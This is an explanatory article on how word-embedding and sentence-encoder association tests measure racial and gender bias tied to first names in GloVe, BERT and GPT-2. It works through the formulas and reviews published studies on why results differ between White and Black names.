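# Why bias tests on language models give different results for White and Black names

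## Names, word vectors and the tests that compare them

A test of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows a link between the first names of White women and female words such as "sister" and "daughter". *Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) ran the same test on the first names of Black women and found no such link.

Bias tests for language models measure how strongly a model associates groups of people with words such as "pleasant", "career" or "woman". Many of them use first names to represent the groups. In these tests, a White or Black name is a first name that mostly White or mostly Black Americans have, or that people associate with that group. Sometimes a test finds a statistically significant association for one group's names but no significant association, or a reversed one, for the matching names of the other group. Such an asymmetric result is hard to interpret,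 because a missing association could mean that the model lacks a stereotype or only that it lacks information about the names.

### Words as vectors

A language model represents a word by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Training on large amounts of text adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar lists. GloVe, which Stanford researchers released in 2014, does this by counting: it tallies which other words occur near each word and compresses the tallies into a few hundred numbers. If "Emily" and "Claire" turn up near the same verbs and nouns, their vectors point in nearly the same direction. No single number in the list stands for "female" or "pleasant". That information lies in how the vectors point relative to one another, and cosine similarity measures it:

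$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Name vectors can hold a good deal of social information. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) took 50 names used by both men and women, such as Kelly and Jesse, and measured how strongly each name's GloVe vector was associated with female words. This measure correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 US census. GloVe picked up the association from the words around each name in web text, without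 any census data.

GloVe embeddings are static, meaning that each spelling has one vector for all its uses. "Ebony" is both a woman's name and a wood, and its single vector blends the two. Lepori left Ebony, Diamond, Precious and Kenya out of the list of Black women's names for this reason. BERT and GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, produce contextual embeddings, which means they compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, based on its context. BERT uses the words on both sides, while GPT-2 uses only the words that come before, so in "Katie is here" the words after "Katie" affect BERT's vector for the name but not GPT-2's.

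A tokenizer has to cut text into units from a fixed vocabulary before any of these models can process it. The GloVe version that Caliskan and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 2.2 million units, which is big enough to hold many uncommon names whole. A name outside a GloVe vocabulary has no vector, so Lepori, who used a smaller version of GloVe, had to drop Trevon because it never occurred in the training text. BERT and GPT-2 have far smaller vocabularies, of roughly 30,000 and 50,000 units, but their tokenizers split any missing word into pieces, so every name gets some vector. For a rare name, the researcher has to represent the name with one fragment's vector or an average over the fragments.

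The larger GloVe also learned from about 250 times as much text as BERT. It was trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web pages, while BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. A name that is uncommon in GloVe's corpus may therefore hardly occur in BERT's.

### Why the tests use names

The practice comes from psychology. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words with two keys as fast as they can. In one round, a participant presses one key for Black names and pleasant words, and the other for White names and unpleasant words. In another round, the pairing switches. If someone is faster when White names share a key with pleasant words, the difference in speed counts as an association between the two.

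Greenwald and colleagues chose names by asking psychology students to judge which were more likely to belong to White or to Black Americans. They then tested 26 White students, with separate runs for men's and women's names. The students responded faster when White names were paired with pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.30 for men's names and 1.03 for women's. Psychologists dispute what these differences in speed measure, but computer scientists adopted the word lists directly.

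Researchers also used names because GloVe has vectors only for single words, and English has no single word for "Black woman". Contextual models accept whole sentences, so a researcher can test "The Black woman is here" as easily as a sentence with a name. Even so, researchers still use names. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) ran several tests with both names and group terms, and found significant associations more often with names. Names also occur in the résumés and messages that real systems process. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to study age, gender and race together.

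### From cosines to a score

Caliskan and colleagues turned the IAT into a calculation, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), with cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. It needs four lists of words. Two are target sets of equal size, X and Y, for instance White names and Black names. The other two are attribute sets, A and B, for instance pleasant and unpleasant words. The calculation starts with the association of one name, w:

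$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive value means that the name lies closer, on average, to the pleasant words. With s(w) as shorthand for this association, the test statistic, T, adds up the associations over each target set and subtracts:

$$T=\sum_{w\in X}s(w)-\sum_{w\in Y}s(w)$$

The effect size, d, puts the gap on a scale that does not depend on the number of names. It uses the average association in each target set, which a bar marks here:

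$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma_{X\cup Y}}$$

The denominator of d is the standard deviation across all the targets together. A wide gap between the two sets therefore increases both the numerator and the denominator, and d can never exceed 2.

Suppose that X contains Emily and Anne, Y contains Keisha and Latoya, and each attribute set has two words. The cosines below are invented.

| Name | love | peace | evil | ugly | s(w,A,B) |
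|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Anne | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Keisha | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Latoya | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Emily's average cosine is 0.28 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, which gives 0.18. The test statistic is (0.18 + 0.10) − (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.20. The two sets average 0.14 and 0.04, the standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.068, and so d = 0.10 / 0.068, or about 1.46. By the usual convention in psychology 0.8 is already a large effect. (All four names lean towards the pleasant words here. The score registers only that two of them lean further.)

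A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce a gap this large. It pools the names, splits them into two sets of the same size in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. The example has six splits, counting X and Y as distinct, and only the actual one reaches 0.20. The next highest, with Emily and Keisha against Anne and Latoya, gets 0.12. So p is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is well above the 0.01 threshold that May and colleagues use, and the result is not significant despite a d of 1.46. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also warns that a large effect size does not guarantee a significant result.

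Published p-values depend partly on how the test was implemented. Caliskan and colleagues describe shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the targets, and later work follows the formula. The formula also counts only arrangements that strictly exceed the real statistic, which would give p = 0 in the example above. May and colleagues include ties, which gives 1/6. Long lists have too many arrangements to check them all, with about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for 32 names a side. Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 at random, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value off its tail, which can yield extremely small values. May and colleagues count the sampled arrangements directly, so they can never report a p-value below 10⁻⁵. Both versions are one-sided, so an association in the direction opposite to the predicted one produces a p-value near 1, which can also happen when there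 is no association.

### The original race result

For their main race test, Caliskan and colleagues used the IAT's names and its 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. They removed the Black names that were too rare in GloVe's 840-billion-token corpus and deleted the same number of White names at random, which left 32 names in each group. The White names were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size (d) of 1.41 and p = 10⁻⁸. Two further tests used 16 names per group from a hiring experiment and gave effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28. The pattern also held in word2vec, another static embedding, which Google had trained on news text.

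This was strong evidence that a standard word embedding encoded an association between race and pleasantness, but only for names common enough to be kept. Black names were deleted because they were too rare, while White names were deleted at random. The main test also pooled men's and women's names, which Greenwald and colleagues had tested separately. Caliskan and colleagues compared their effect size with a single human effect size of 1.17, which is the average of the two IAT results.

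Researchers still use the test. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied WEAT to gender alongside an audit of simulated hiring and obtained effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version for chat models that needs no vectors. This version prompts the model to pair words about careers and families with names such as Ben and Julia, and computes the score from the pairs.

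### Names inside sentences

A contextual model works on sentences, so a name alone is an unusual input. May and colleagues therefore put each name into short templates that add almost no meaning, such as "This is Katie.", "Katie is here." and "The person's name is Katie." They did the same with the attribute words, as in "There is love." and "This is evil." The model turns each sentence into one vector, and the test applies the WEAT formulas unchanged to these vectors. May and colleagues named this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

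They repeated the race test on seven models. For GloVe, they averaged the word vectors in each sentence, and d fell from 1.41 for bare names to 0.52 for sentences but stayed significant. The sentence templates probably caused part of that drop, because their words enter every average and the differences between templates add to the standard deviation in the denominator of d. BERT gave −0.11 for bare names and 0.05 for sentences, neither significant.

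The SEAT results don't establish that BERT has less racial bias than GloVe because, as May and colleagues warned, SEAT can "detect presence of bias, but not its absence". These models learned from ordinary text with no explicit control for bias, so a null result is weak grounds for thinking them unbiased. Some of the results also seemed inconsistent. One test compares mathematics with the arts and another compares science with the arts, each against male and female words, so the two should agree. For BERT, on sentences, the p-values were 10⁻⁵ and 0.14. May and colleagues suspected that the templates carried more meaning than they had intended, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure of likeness in such models. When White names show a clear association and Black names show none, the null result for Black names therefore tells us little until something else rules out a failure of the test.

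The choice of vector also affects the results. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) kept the templates but used the vector of the name within the sentence instead of the vector for the whole sentence. Across six contextual models, at least one of the two methods gave a significant association in 93 cases, but both did in only 35 of them.

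### Two meanings of "matched gender"

Studies often compare White and Black names "of the same gender", which can mean either of two designs. The first compares White names with Black names within a gender, such as Emily and Anne with Keisha and Latoya. May and colleagues used this design to test the stereotype of the angry Black woman, with White and Black women's names as targets and words such as "loud" and "calm" as attributes. For bare names, the effect size d was 1.10 and significant in GloVe, but −0.32 and not significant in BERT. The second design compares men's names with women's names within each race, then compares the two results. Lepori used this design to probe BERT. Tan and Celis used both designs for both genders and both races, making four comparisons, with pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes.

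A test that compares White and Black names of the same gender combines both races in a single score, so we can't tell which group's names produced the gap. If the test instead compares male and female names within each race, each racial group has its own score, and we can see whether the results differ between the groups.

The two designs measure the same asymmetry until each gap is divided by a standard deviation. Suppose that the average association with female words is 0.18 for White women's names, 0.08 for White men's, 0.06 for Black women's and 0.05 for Black men's (again invented numbers). The gender gap is 0.10 among White names and 0.01 among Black names, a difference of 0.09. The race gap is 0.12 among women's names and 0.03 among men's, also a difference of 0.09. The two differences must match because both calculations add and subtract the same four averages. But d divides each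 gap by a different standard deviation, and a significance threshold then separates the results into significant and null, so the published scores from the two designs can disagree even when the underlying averages are the same.

### Four explanations

More than one explanation for asymmetric results can be true at once. For example, a name could have a poor vector because it rarely appears in the training text.

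1. The model represents some names poorly, so that its embeddings carry less usable information about Black names than about White ones; this is a representation gap, and it is how Lepori interprets the BERT result.
2. The training text is uneven, as Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, found when they counted names in the text behind BERT, GPT-2 and two other models and saw that women's names and non-White names were rarer.
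3. The measurement misleads, because the formula, the cosine, the templates or the short lists of names create a difference that the model does not have or hide one that it does.
4. The model has learned a real difference in how people write about the groups, which is close to the view of Jiang and Fellbaum (2020), in *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, who also found BERT's link between Black women's names and femininity to be weak and saw in it a mirror of those women's marginal place in society.

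## Tests that gave different results for White and Black names

In BERT, words such as "mother" and "sister" lie closer to Black men's names than to Black women's names, while among White names they lie closer to women's. Lepori found this while checking that the names were informative enough for a larger experiment, and then dropped names from the rest of the BERT work. Other researchers have also found different results for the two groups, including some where the association appears for Black names but not White ones.

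### Closeness to female words

Lepori used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a neuroscience method for comparing patterns of brain activity. RSA compares the distances between items instead of the vectors themselves. Each run used ten Black women's names, ten Black men's names and ten female words, which form 435 pairs. The dissimilarity of a pair is one minus Spearman's rank correlation between the two embeddings, which uses the order of the numbers in each embedding and ignores their exact sizes. These 435 values form the reference geometry, which records how far each of the 30 items is from every other.

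Lepori compared this chart with two idealised ones, the hypothesis models. One assumes that the women's names belong with the female words and the men's names stand apart, and the other swaps the men and the women. Each has a 0 for pairs that should be close and a 1 for pairs that should be far apart:

| Pair | Women's names go with female words | Men's names go with female words |
|---|---|---|
| Two items of the same kind | 0 | 0 |
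| Woman's name and female word | 0 | 1 |
| Man's name and female word | 1 | 0 |
| Woman's name and man's name | 1 | 1 |

The fit of a hypothesis model is its rank correlation with the reference geometry. Real embeddings don't separate neatly into two groups, so usually neither fit is high, and the result depends on which is higher. Lepori repeated the procedure on 100 random samples of names and words. He then used a sign test, which counts the samples in which one hypothesis fitted better than the other and gives the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a count at least that lopsided.

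The two hypotheses disagree only about pairs of a name and a female word, so the rest of the chart cancels out when one fit is subtracted from the other. Suppose that all 435 pairs stand in order from most to least alike. Let $\bar r_W$ be the average position of the pairs that join a female word to a woman's name, and $\bar r_M$ the average for a man's name. Then, leaving ties aside, the two fits differ by

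$$s_W-s_M\approx\frac{\bar r_M-\bar r_W}{272}$$

A difference of 0.1 in fit therefore means about 27 places in the ranking. These are Lepori's results for names, all with p below .001:

| Embedding | Group 1 | Group 2 | Fit if group 1 goes with female words | Fit if group 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Black women | Black men | .375 | .176 |
| GloVe | Black women | White women | .091 | .669 |
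| BERT | Black women | Black men | .116 | .323 |
| BERT | White women | White men | .373 | .020 |

In GloVe, female words are about 54 places closer to Black women's names than to Black men's. In BERT, they are about 56 places closer to Black men's names than to Black women's, but 96 places closer to White women's names than to White men's.

Lepori concluded that BERT's embeddings of Black women's names are "quite semantically impoverished" and do not reliably encode identity. But missing information alone would not explain BERT's gap, which is as wide as the correct gap in GloVe. If the vectors held nothing about gender, female words would be about equally far from the men's and women's names, and the two fits would be roughly equal. Luck could account for some of the gap, because all 100 samples reuse the same 13 names on each side, and a chance pattern in those names would come out as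 significant in the sign test.

Poor embeddings could produce a reversal in a more specific way. Lepori's measure uses only closeness to female words, whereas a WEAT with male and female attributes would subtract closeness to male words. On Lepori's measure, anything that moves Black men's names closer to common English words in general would therefore look like femininity. If BERT handles Leroy and Marquis more like ordinary words than it handles Latanya and Lakisha, because of how often the names occur or how the tokenizer splits them, the men's names could be closer than the women's to both "mother" and "father". The women's names would still be poorly represented, but the reversal would have nothing to do with gender. Repeating the test with male words would check this explanation, but Lepori doesn't report doing so.

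### The direction from "he" to "she"

Jiang and Fellbaum studied a similar question in the same model, BERT-base-cased, but with a measure that contrasts male with female. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. For the vectors of "he", "him", "she" and "her", that direction runs from the male pronouns to the female ones, and PCA removes whatever all four words have in common. They then checked where 13 names from each group fell along that direction.

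White names and Black men's names fell on the side of the matching pronouns, while Black women's names fell near zero. Black women's names were nearer to the female end than Black men's names, but not near enough to count as female, so this is a null result rather than a reversal like the one Lepori found. The difference fits the idea that closeness to common words in general caused Lepori's reversal, although the two studies also used different female words and partly different names.

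Jiang and Fellbaum also ran PCA on the names themselves. Among White names, the main direction separated men's names from women's and had a cosine of .50 with the pronoun direction, compared with −.03 for the main direction among Black names. Two random directions in BERT-base's 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about .04 of zero, so the main direction among Black names has no visible relation to gender.

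Neither of the two largest components separated Black men's names from Black women's, but the vectors may still encode gender. PCA orders components by how much variation they explain. If Black names differ from one another mainly in spelling or familiarity, that difference comes first, and gender could be in a smaller component.

When Jiang and Fellbaum pooled all four groups, the largest component separated Black names from White ones, apart from a few Black men's names. The direction from White to Black names was also similar for men and women, with a cosine of .55. BERT's vectors therefore contain consistent information that distinguishes the Black names as a set, whether that is race itself or something that goes with it, such as rarity. They contain little or no information about the gender of these names.

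Black women's names were slightly closer to the male pronouns than White women's names were (a cosine of −.15), while race made almost no difference among men's names (.04). Jiang and Fellbaum take this as a sign that the model's default "she" is a White woman. They connect it with intersectional invisibility, the idea in psychology that people in two subordinate groups go unnoticed because they are not typical members of either. But a model trained on too little text about these names would also place them near zero on the pronoun direction, so this result alone can't show whether the model learned a White default or had too little data.

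### The same question without names

Phrases such as "Black woman" avoid the problem of rare names, because each word is common and the phrase states the gender. Lepori put such phrases into the templates of May and colleagues, as in "The Black woman is here", and took BERT's vector for the word "Black" or "White" in each sentence. To represent the female concept, Lepori took the vectors for female words in sentences that mention no race, such as "girl" in "The girl is there". The fit was .050 for the hypothesis that links Black women with the female words and .110 for the hypothesis that links White women with them.

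A model that had learned the word "woman" mostly from text about White women would produce this result, because "woman" on its own would then lie closer to the phrase for White women. Missing information about names can't explain it. Lepori's companion test gave the same kind of result for race. It compared the "Black" of "Black person" with the gender words in "Black woman" and "Black man", and "man" matched better, at .289 against .253. In GloVe, Black men's names were also closer than Black women's to a list containing "Black", "Africa" and the names of countries such as Jamaica and Nigeria (.298 against .174).

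So in these tests "woman" is associated more with White people than with Black people, and "Black" is associated more with men than with women. Lepori had predicted both results from intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's account of how Black women face forms of discrimination that neither White women nor Black men share. This supports the explanation that the model has learned a real difference in how people write about the groups.

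This evidence is limited, however. The gap between .050 and .110 is only about 16 places in the ranking. The version of BERT in this test ignores capital letters, so it cannot use them to tell the racial terms "Black" and "White" from the colour words. Lepori reports no matching test of "Black man" and "White man" against male words, so "White" may lie closer than "Black" to words for people of either gender. The phrase test also compares Black women with White women, whereas the reversal in BERT is between Black women and Black men. If BERT treats "woman" as White by default, that would weaken the link between Black women's names and female words, but it would not explain why Black men's names are closer to female words than Black women's names are.

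Among the name results, the GloVe comparison of Black and White women is the most similar to the phrase test, with a gap of about 157 places (.091 against .669). GloVe's vectors for Black women's names do hold usable information about gender, since they are closer to the female words than those for Black men's names, though much further away than those for White women's names. A complete lack of gender information is therefore unlikely to explain the GloVe gap, but Black women's names could still have noisier vectors because they are rarer.

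In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) represented men, women, White people and Black people by lists of twelve group words each instead of names. For each of 100 trait adjectives, such as "honest" and "bossy", they subtracted its cosine with the words for one gender from its cosine with the words for the other, and did the same for race. The two differences place the trait in one of four quadrants. The table gives the number of traits in each quadrant for three of their six embeddings. Lepori used the smaller GloVe.

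| Embedding | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 840 billion tokens | 59 | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| GloVe, 6 billion tokens | 46 | 21 | 10 | 23 |
| BERT, group words in templates | 26 | 61 | 7 | 6 |

In the larger GloVe, traits on the White side lean male by about two to one, while those on the Black side split evenly. In BERT, the White side leans female and the Black side again splits about evenly. In the smaller GloVe, the White side leans male and the Black side leans female. Gender patterns can therefore differ by race even in a test without names, but the pattern depends on the model and its training text.

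An even split of 11 or 13 traits is weak evidence. The procedure for static embeddings also combines separate race and gender scores, so it can't detect an association specific to Black women. Charlesworth and colleagues checked the procedure against US labour statistics for 143 occupations. It placed 57% of them in the correct race-and-gender quadrant, which was not significantly better than chance. For a subset of occupations with a clear demographic profile, it was correct for 69%.

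Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, used names and the larger GloVe to look for words tied specifically to Black women. Their test list had 98 words, 14 of which were stereotypes of Black women that people had volunteered in an earlier survey, including "unfeminine". If GloVe tied that word to Black women's names, it would be direct evidence that the model had learned this description of them. The method classified 81.6% of the 98 words correctly, and Guo and Caliskan compare this with a random rate of 14.3%. But a rule that rejected every word would be right for 84 of the 98, or 85.7%, so the method's accuracy is weak evidence that GloVe learned these particular stereotypes.

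### Pleasantness within each race

Tan and Celis tested pleasantness instead of femininity. They took their names for Black men, Black women and White women from the source that Lepori later used, a study of online advertising, and their White men's names from older association tests. Their five tests cover different pairs of groups:

| Test | Names compared |
|---|---|
| +I1 | White women and Black women |
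| +I2 | Black men and Black women |
| +I3 | White men and Black men |
| +I4 | White men and White women |
| +I5 | White men and Black women |

A positive effect size means that the first-named group is closer to the pleasant words. The within-race tests are therefore +I2 for Black names and +I4 for White names, and a positive score favours the men in both. The next table gives these scores for five models, first using one vector for the whole template sentence, then using the vector for the name within it. GPT is OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-2, and the number after GPT-2 is the model's size in millions of parameters.

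| Model | Black names, sentence vector | White names, sentence vector | Black names, name vector | White names, name vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +0.89 | +0.14 | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| BERT-large | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.10 | +0.50 |
| GPT | −0.80 | −0.45 | +0.20 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 (117) | −0.66 | +0.28 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| GPT-2 (345) | −0.88 | −0.07 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

In BERT-base's sentence vectors, Black men's names lie significantly closer to pleasant words than Black women's names do (+0.89), while the score for White names is small and not significant (+0.14). In the smaller GPT-2's name vectors, the score for Black names is significant (+0.31), but the score for White names (−0.31) is not. The test is one-sided, so a negative score can't be significant. All the significant effects that Tan and Celis found were positive, and only two of them came from +I4.

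There may therefore be an association that favours women even when +I4 gives a null result. That direction is plausible because Tan and Celis, using another list of names, found women's names far closer than men's to pleasant words in GloVe, with a score of −1.31.

In these results, the association appears for Black names and not for White ones, the opposite of what Lepori found. The two findings are compatible because closeness to "mother" is different from closeness to "pleasant". But if the model's vectors for Black names were too poor to separate men from women at all, the BERT-base score would be hard to explain, unless something other than gender separates the men's names from the women's.

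Nor is there a consistent direction across models. In the ten pairs of scores in the table, the score for Black names is higher than the one for White names five times and lower five times. (BERT-large's exact 0.00 also turns up in two other tests that involve Black women's names, +I1 and the test of the angry Black woman stereotype, and may be a computing fault.)

In BERT-base, the same names and templates give different results depending on which vector is used. With sentence vectors, White men's and White women's names are about equally close to the pleasant words in the five tests, Black men's names are further away, and Black women's names are furthest. With name vectors, women's names are closer to the pleasant words than men's in both races. White names are closer than Black names of the same gender with both kinds of vector (1.35 and 0.98 for +I1, 0.94 and 0.85 for +I3). In this model,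 the race gap is more robust than the gender gap, and any difference between the gender gaps for White and Black names is less robust still.

Tan and Celis also counted significant results. They found nine for +I3 and two for +I4, and inferred from these counts that race matters more than gender in these models. A conference reviewer of their paper objected to counting significant effects and asked what the negative scores meant.

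*Mind Your Bias* (2022) re-ran several of these test methods on the original models and two newer ones, though not on +I1 to +I5. Its BERT results agreed well with those of Tan and Celis. Its GPT-2 results differed greatly from theirs, and the paper could attribute the difference only to the templates or the version of the model. The GPT-2 asymmetry of +0.31 against −0.31 therefore deserves less weight than the BERT one. The paper also traced the published scores for ELMo, an older contextual model not in the table above, to a coding error that fetched vectors for characters instead of words.

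Studies also disagree on BERT. Tan and Celis repeated May and colleagues' angry Black woman test with bare names and got the same GloVe score, which suggests that the word lists and formula matched. For BERT, they got +1.23 with the base version and +1.69 with the large one, compared with −0.32 in the earlier study. The difference must come largely from the version of BERT or from how each study extracted the vectors.

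### Names in ordinary sentences

"This is Latoya." is hardly a typical sentence, and a result that changes with the template or the vector may not reflect how a model treats a name in use. Guo and Caliskan replaced the templates with Reddit comments from 2014 in their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). They collected comments containing each name and attribute word, and had the model compute a vector for the word in each comment. Then they picked one vector at random for every word, calculated the usual effect size, and repeated this many times. The test pools the resulting effect sizes, $d_i$, into a weighted average:

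$$\text{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,d_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance within one draw and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between draws, so noisier draws get less weight. Guo and Caliskan treat Tan and Celis's scores as single draws from such a distribution. That would help explain why those scores change sign so easily, especially in GPT-2, whose scores varied most across contexts.

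Their supplementary results compare every pair of groups, using 12 names per group and 1,000 draws per test. The within-race comparisons for BERT and GPT-2 are below. A positive score means men's names lie closer to the first attribute and women's names to the second.

| Attributes | BERT, White names | BERT, Black names | GPT-2, White names | GPT-2, Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant / unpleasant | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.53 | −0.24 |
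| Career / family | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics / arts | 0.34 | 0.79 | −0.41 | −0.17 |
| Science / arts | −0.11 | 0.47 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

On pleasantness, BERT's results are almost the same for White and Black names. Women's names lie closer to pleasant words in both races, as they do in BERT-base when Tan and Celis use the vector of the name. No other result matches their sentence-vector result, which shows an extra penalty for Black women's names. In GPT-2, women's names are also closer to pleasant words in both races, so the positive score that Tan and Celis report for Black names has no support here. GPT is the only model in this set with a significant result for one race but not the other. Its score is −0.01 for White names, which is not significant, and −0.19 for Black names, which is small but significant.

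BERT's results for White and Black names differ most clearly on science and the arts. Among Black names, BERT associates men's names with science and women's names with the arts, which is the usual stereotype. Among White names, the association is weak and reversed. The result held when Guo and Caliskan gave every model the same set of sentences, with scores of 0.52 for Black names and −0.04 for White names. BERT also associates men with mathematics more strongly among Black names in both versions of the test.

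With 1,000 draws in the pool, even BERT's score of −0.11 has a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Nonsignificant results are therefore rare, so conclusions have to rest on the size of the effect rather than its significance.

Black names clearly show gender differences in CEAT, where BERT's career and family score is slightly larger for them than for White names. This seems to conflict with Lepori and with Jiang and Fellbaum. The choice of names may explain part of the conflict, since CEAT's and Lepori's lists of Black names have only six women's names and four men's names in common. The surrounding sentence probably matters more. A comment about Lakisha may also contain "she", "her" or "sister", and BERT's vector for the name can then include gender information from those words. BERT could therefore treat a name as a woman's in nearly every real sentence, even if the name on its own has only a weak link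 to gender.

The same feature makes the science result harder to interpret. Reddit comments that mention Jerome or Lionel may deal with different subjects from those that mention Tanisha or Yvette, and the name vectors will reflect some of that difference. The asymmetry could therefore come from what Reddit users wrote in 2014 as much as from what BERT learned in training. *Mind Your Bias* reproduced CEAT's published scores with only marginal differences, but the re-run also sampled Reddit comments, so it can't separate the two sources. To separate them, a researcher would have to put Black and White names into the same comments and compare the vectors again.

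## What a single bias score leaves out

A WEAT score measures how far apart two groups of names lie on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, but it doesn't show where either group lies on that scale. The larger GloVe gives similar effect sizes (d) for pleasantness in two tests: 1.21 for young people's names against old people's names, and 1.53 for musical instruments against weapons. The instruments lie closer to the pleasant words and the weapons closer to the unpleasant ones, but young and old names both lie closer to the pleasant words, the young names by more.

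A score of zero is just as ambiguous. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that d can be 0 even when the names have clear associations. Suppose Emily and Keisha each have an association of −0.2, and Anne and Latoya each have −0.1. All four names lean towards the unpleasant words, but the White names and the Black names have the same average, so d is 0.

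### Three levels of the same test

*ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) addresses this problem by reporting each group's own association alongside the gap between the groups. Its Multilevel Embedding Association Test has three levels, and Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT.

Level 2 takes one target set, T, at a time. For each attribute word x, it averages the cosines between x and all the names in the set:

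$$u(T,x)=\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T}\cos(t,x)$$

It then compares these averages for the pleasant words (A) and the unpleasant words (B):

$$d_{A,B,T}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}u(T,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}u(T,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}u(T,x)}$$

The Level 2 numerator is the group's average association, and Level 1 uses the difference between the groups' averages. Level 2 divides by the spread among attribute words instead of the spread among names, and its permutation test also shuffles the attribute words instead of the names.

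Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each pairing of a target set with an attribute set, without subtracting between groups or rescaling.

At Level 2, a group can lean towards A, towards B or towards neither, so a test of two groups has nine possible outcomes. A lean counts if it is statistically significant and has an effect size of at least 0.2. Wolfe and colleagues sort the nine outcomes into four patterns, all of which occur in GloVe:

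| Pattern | Meaning | Example in GloVe | Level 1 d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent | The groups lean towards opposite attributes | Flowers towards pleasant, insects towards unpleasant | 1.50 |
| Uniform | Both groups lean towards the same attribute | Young and old names towards pleasant | 1.21 |
| Singular | Only one group leans | Women's names towards family, men's names towards neither career nor family | 1.81 |
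| Non-directional | Neither group leans | Mathematics and the arts, with male and female words | 1.05 |

Of the ten tests that Caliskan and colleagues ran, only flowers against insects and instruments against weapons show a divergent pattern. None of the tests of social groups shows one, although people often read a large d as evidence of a divergent pattern.

### The GloVe race tests again

These are the results for the three race tests, with asterisks marking the significant ones. The first two values of d differ by 0.01 from those Caliskan and colleagues published.

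| Names per group, words per attribute set | Level 1 d | White names, Level 2 | Black names, Level 2 | White names, mean cosine with pleasant / unpleasant | Black names, mean cosine with pleasant / unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 names, 25 words | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 | .12 / .09 | −.01 / .00 |
| 16 names, 25 words | 1.49* | 0.35 | −0.39 | .11 / .08 | .00 / .01 |
| 16 names, 8 words | 1.28* | 1.12* | 0.63 | .18 / .10 | .02 / .00 |

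In the test with 8 words, White names are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones by .18 − .10 = .08. For Black names the difference is .02 − .00 = .02. The gap between the groups is therefore .06, and nearly all of it comes from the White names' lean towards pleasant words. Black names also lean slightly towards pleasant words, though not significantly, so the effect size of d = 1.28 doesn't show that GloVe links Black names with unpleasantness.

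In both tests with 25 words, White names lean towards the pleasant words by .03 and Black names lean towards the unpleasant words by .01. The gap between the two groups is .04, but neither lean is statistically significant on its own, so the pattern is non-directional even though the effect size (d) is larger than in the test with 8 words.

The two 16-name tests use the same names, so which way the Black names lean depends on the attribute words. A claim about Black names alone is therefore weaker here than a claim about the gap between White and Black names, which favours White names in all three tests.

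The raw cosines also contain a bigger difference, which the WEAT formula removes. In the test with 8 words, White names have an average cosine of .14 with the pleasant and unpleasant words combined, compared with .01 for Black names. That difference of .13 is about twice the gap in pleasantness. White names are even closer to the unpleasant words (.10) than Black names are to the pleasant ones (.02).

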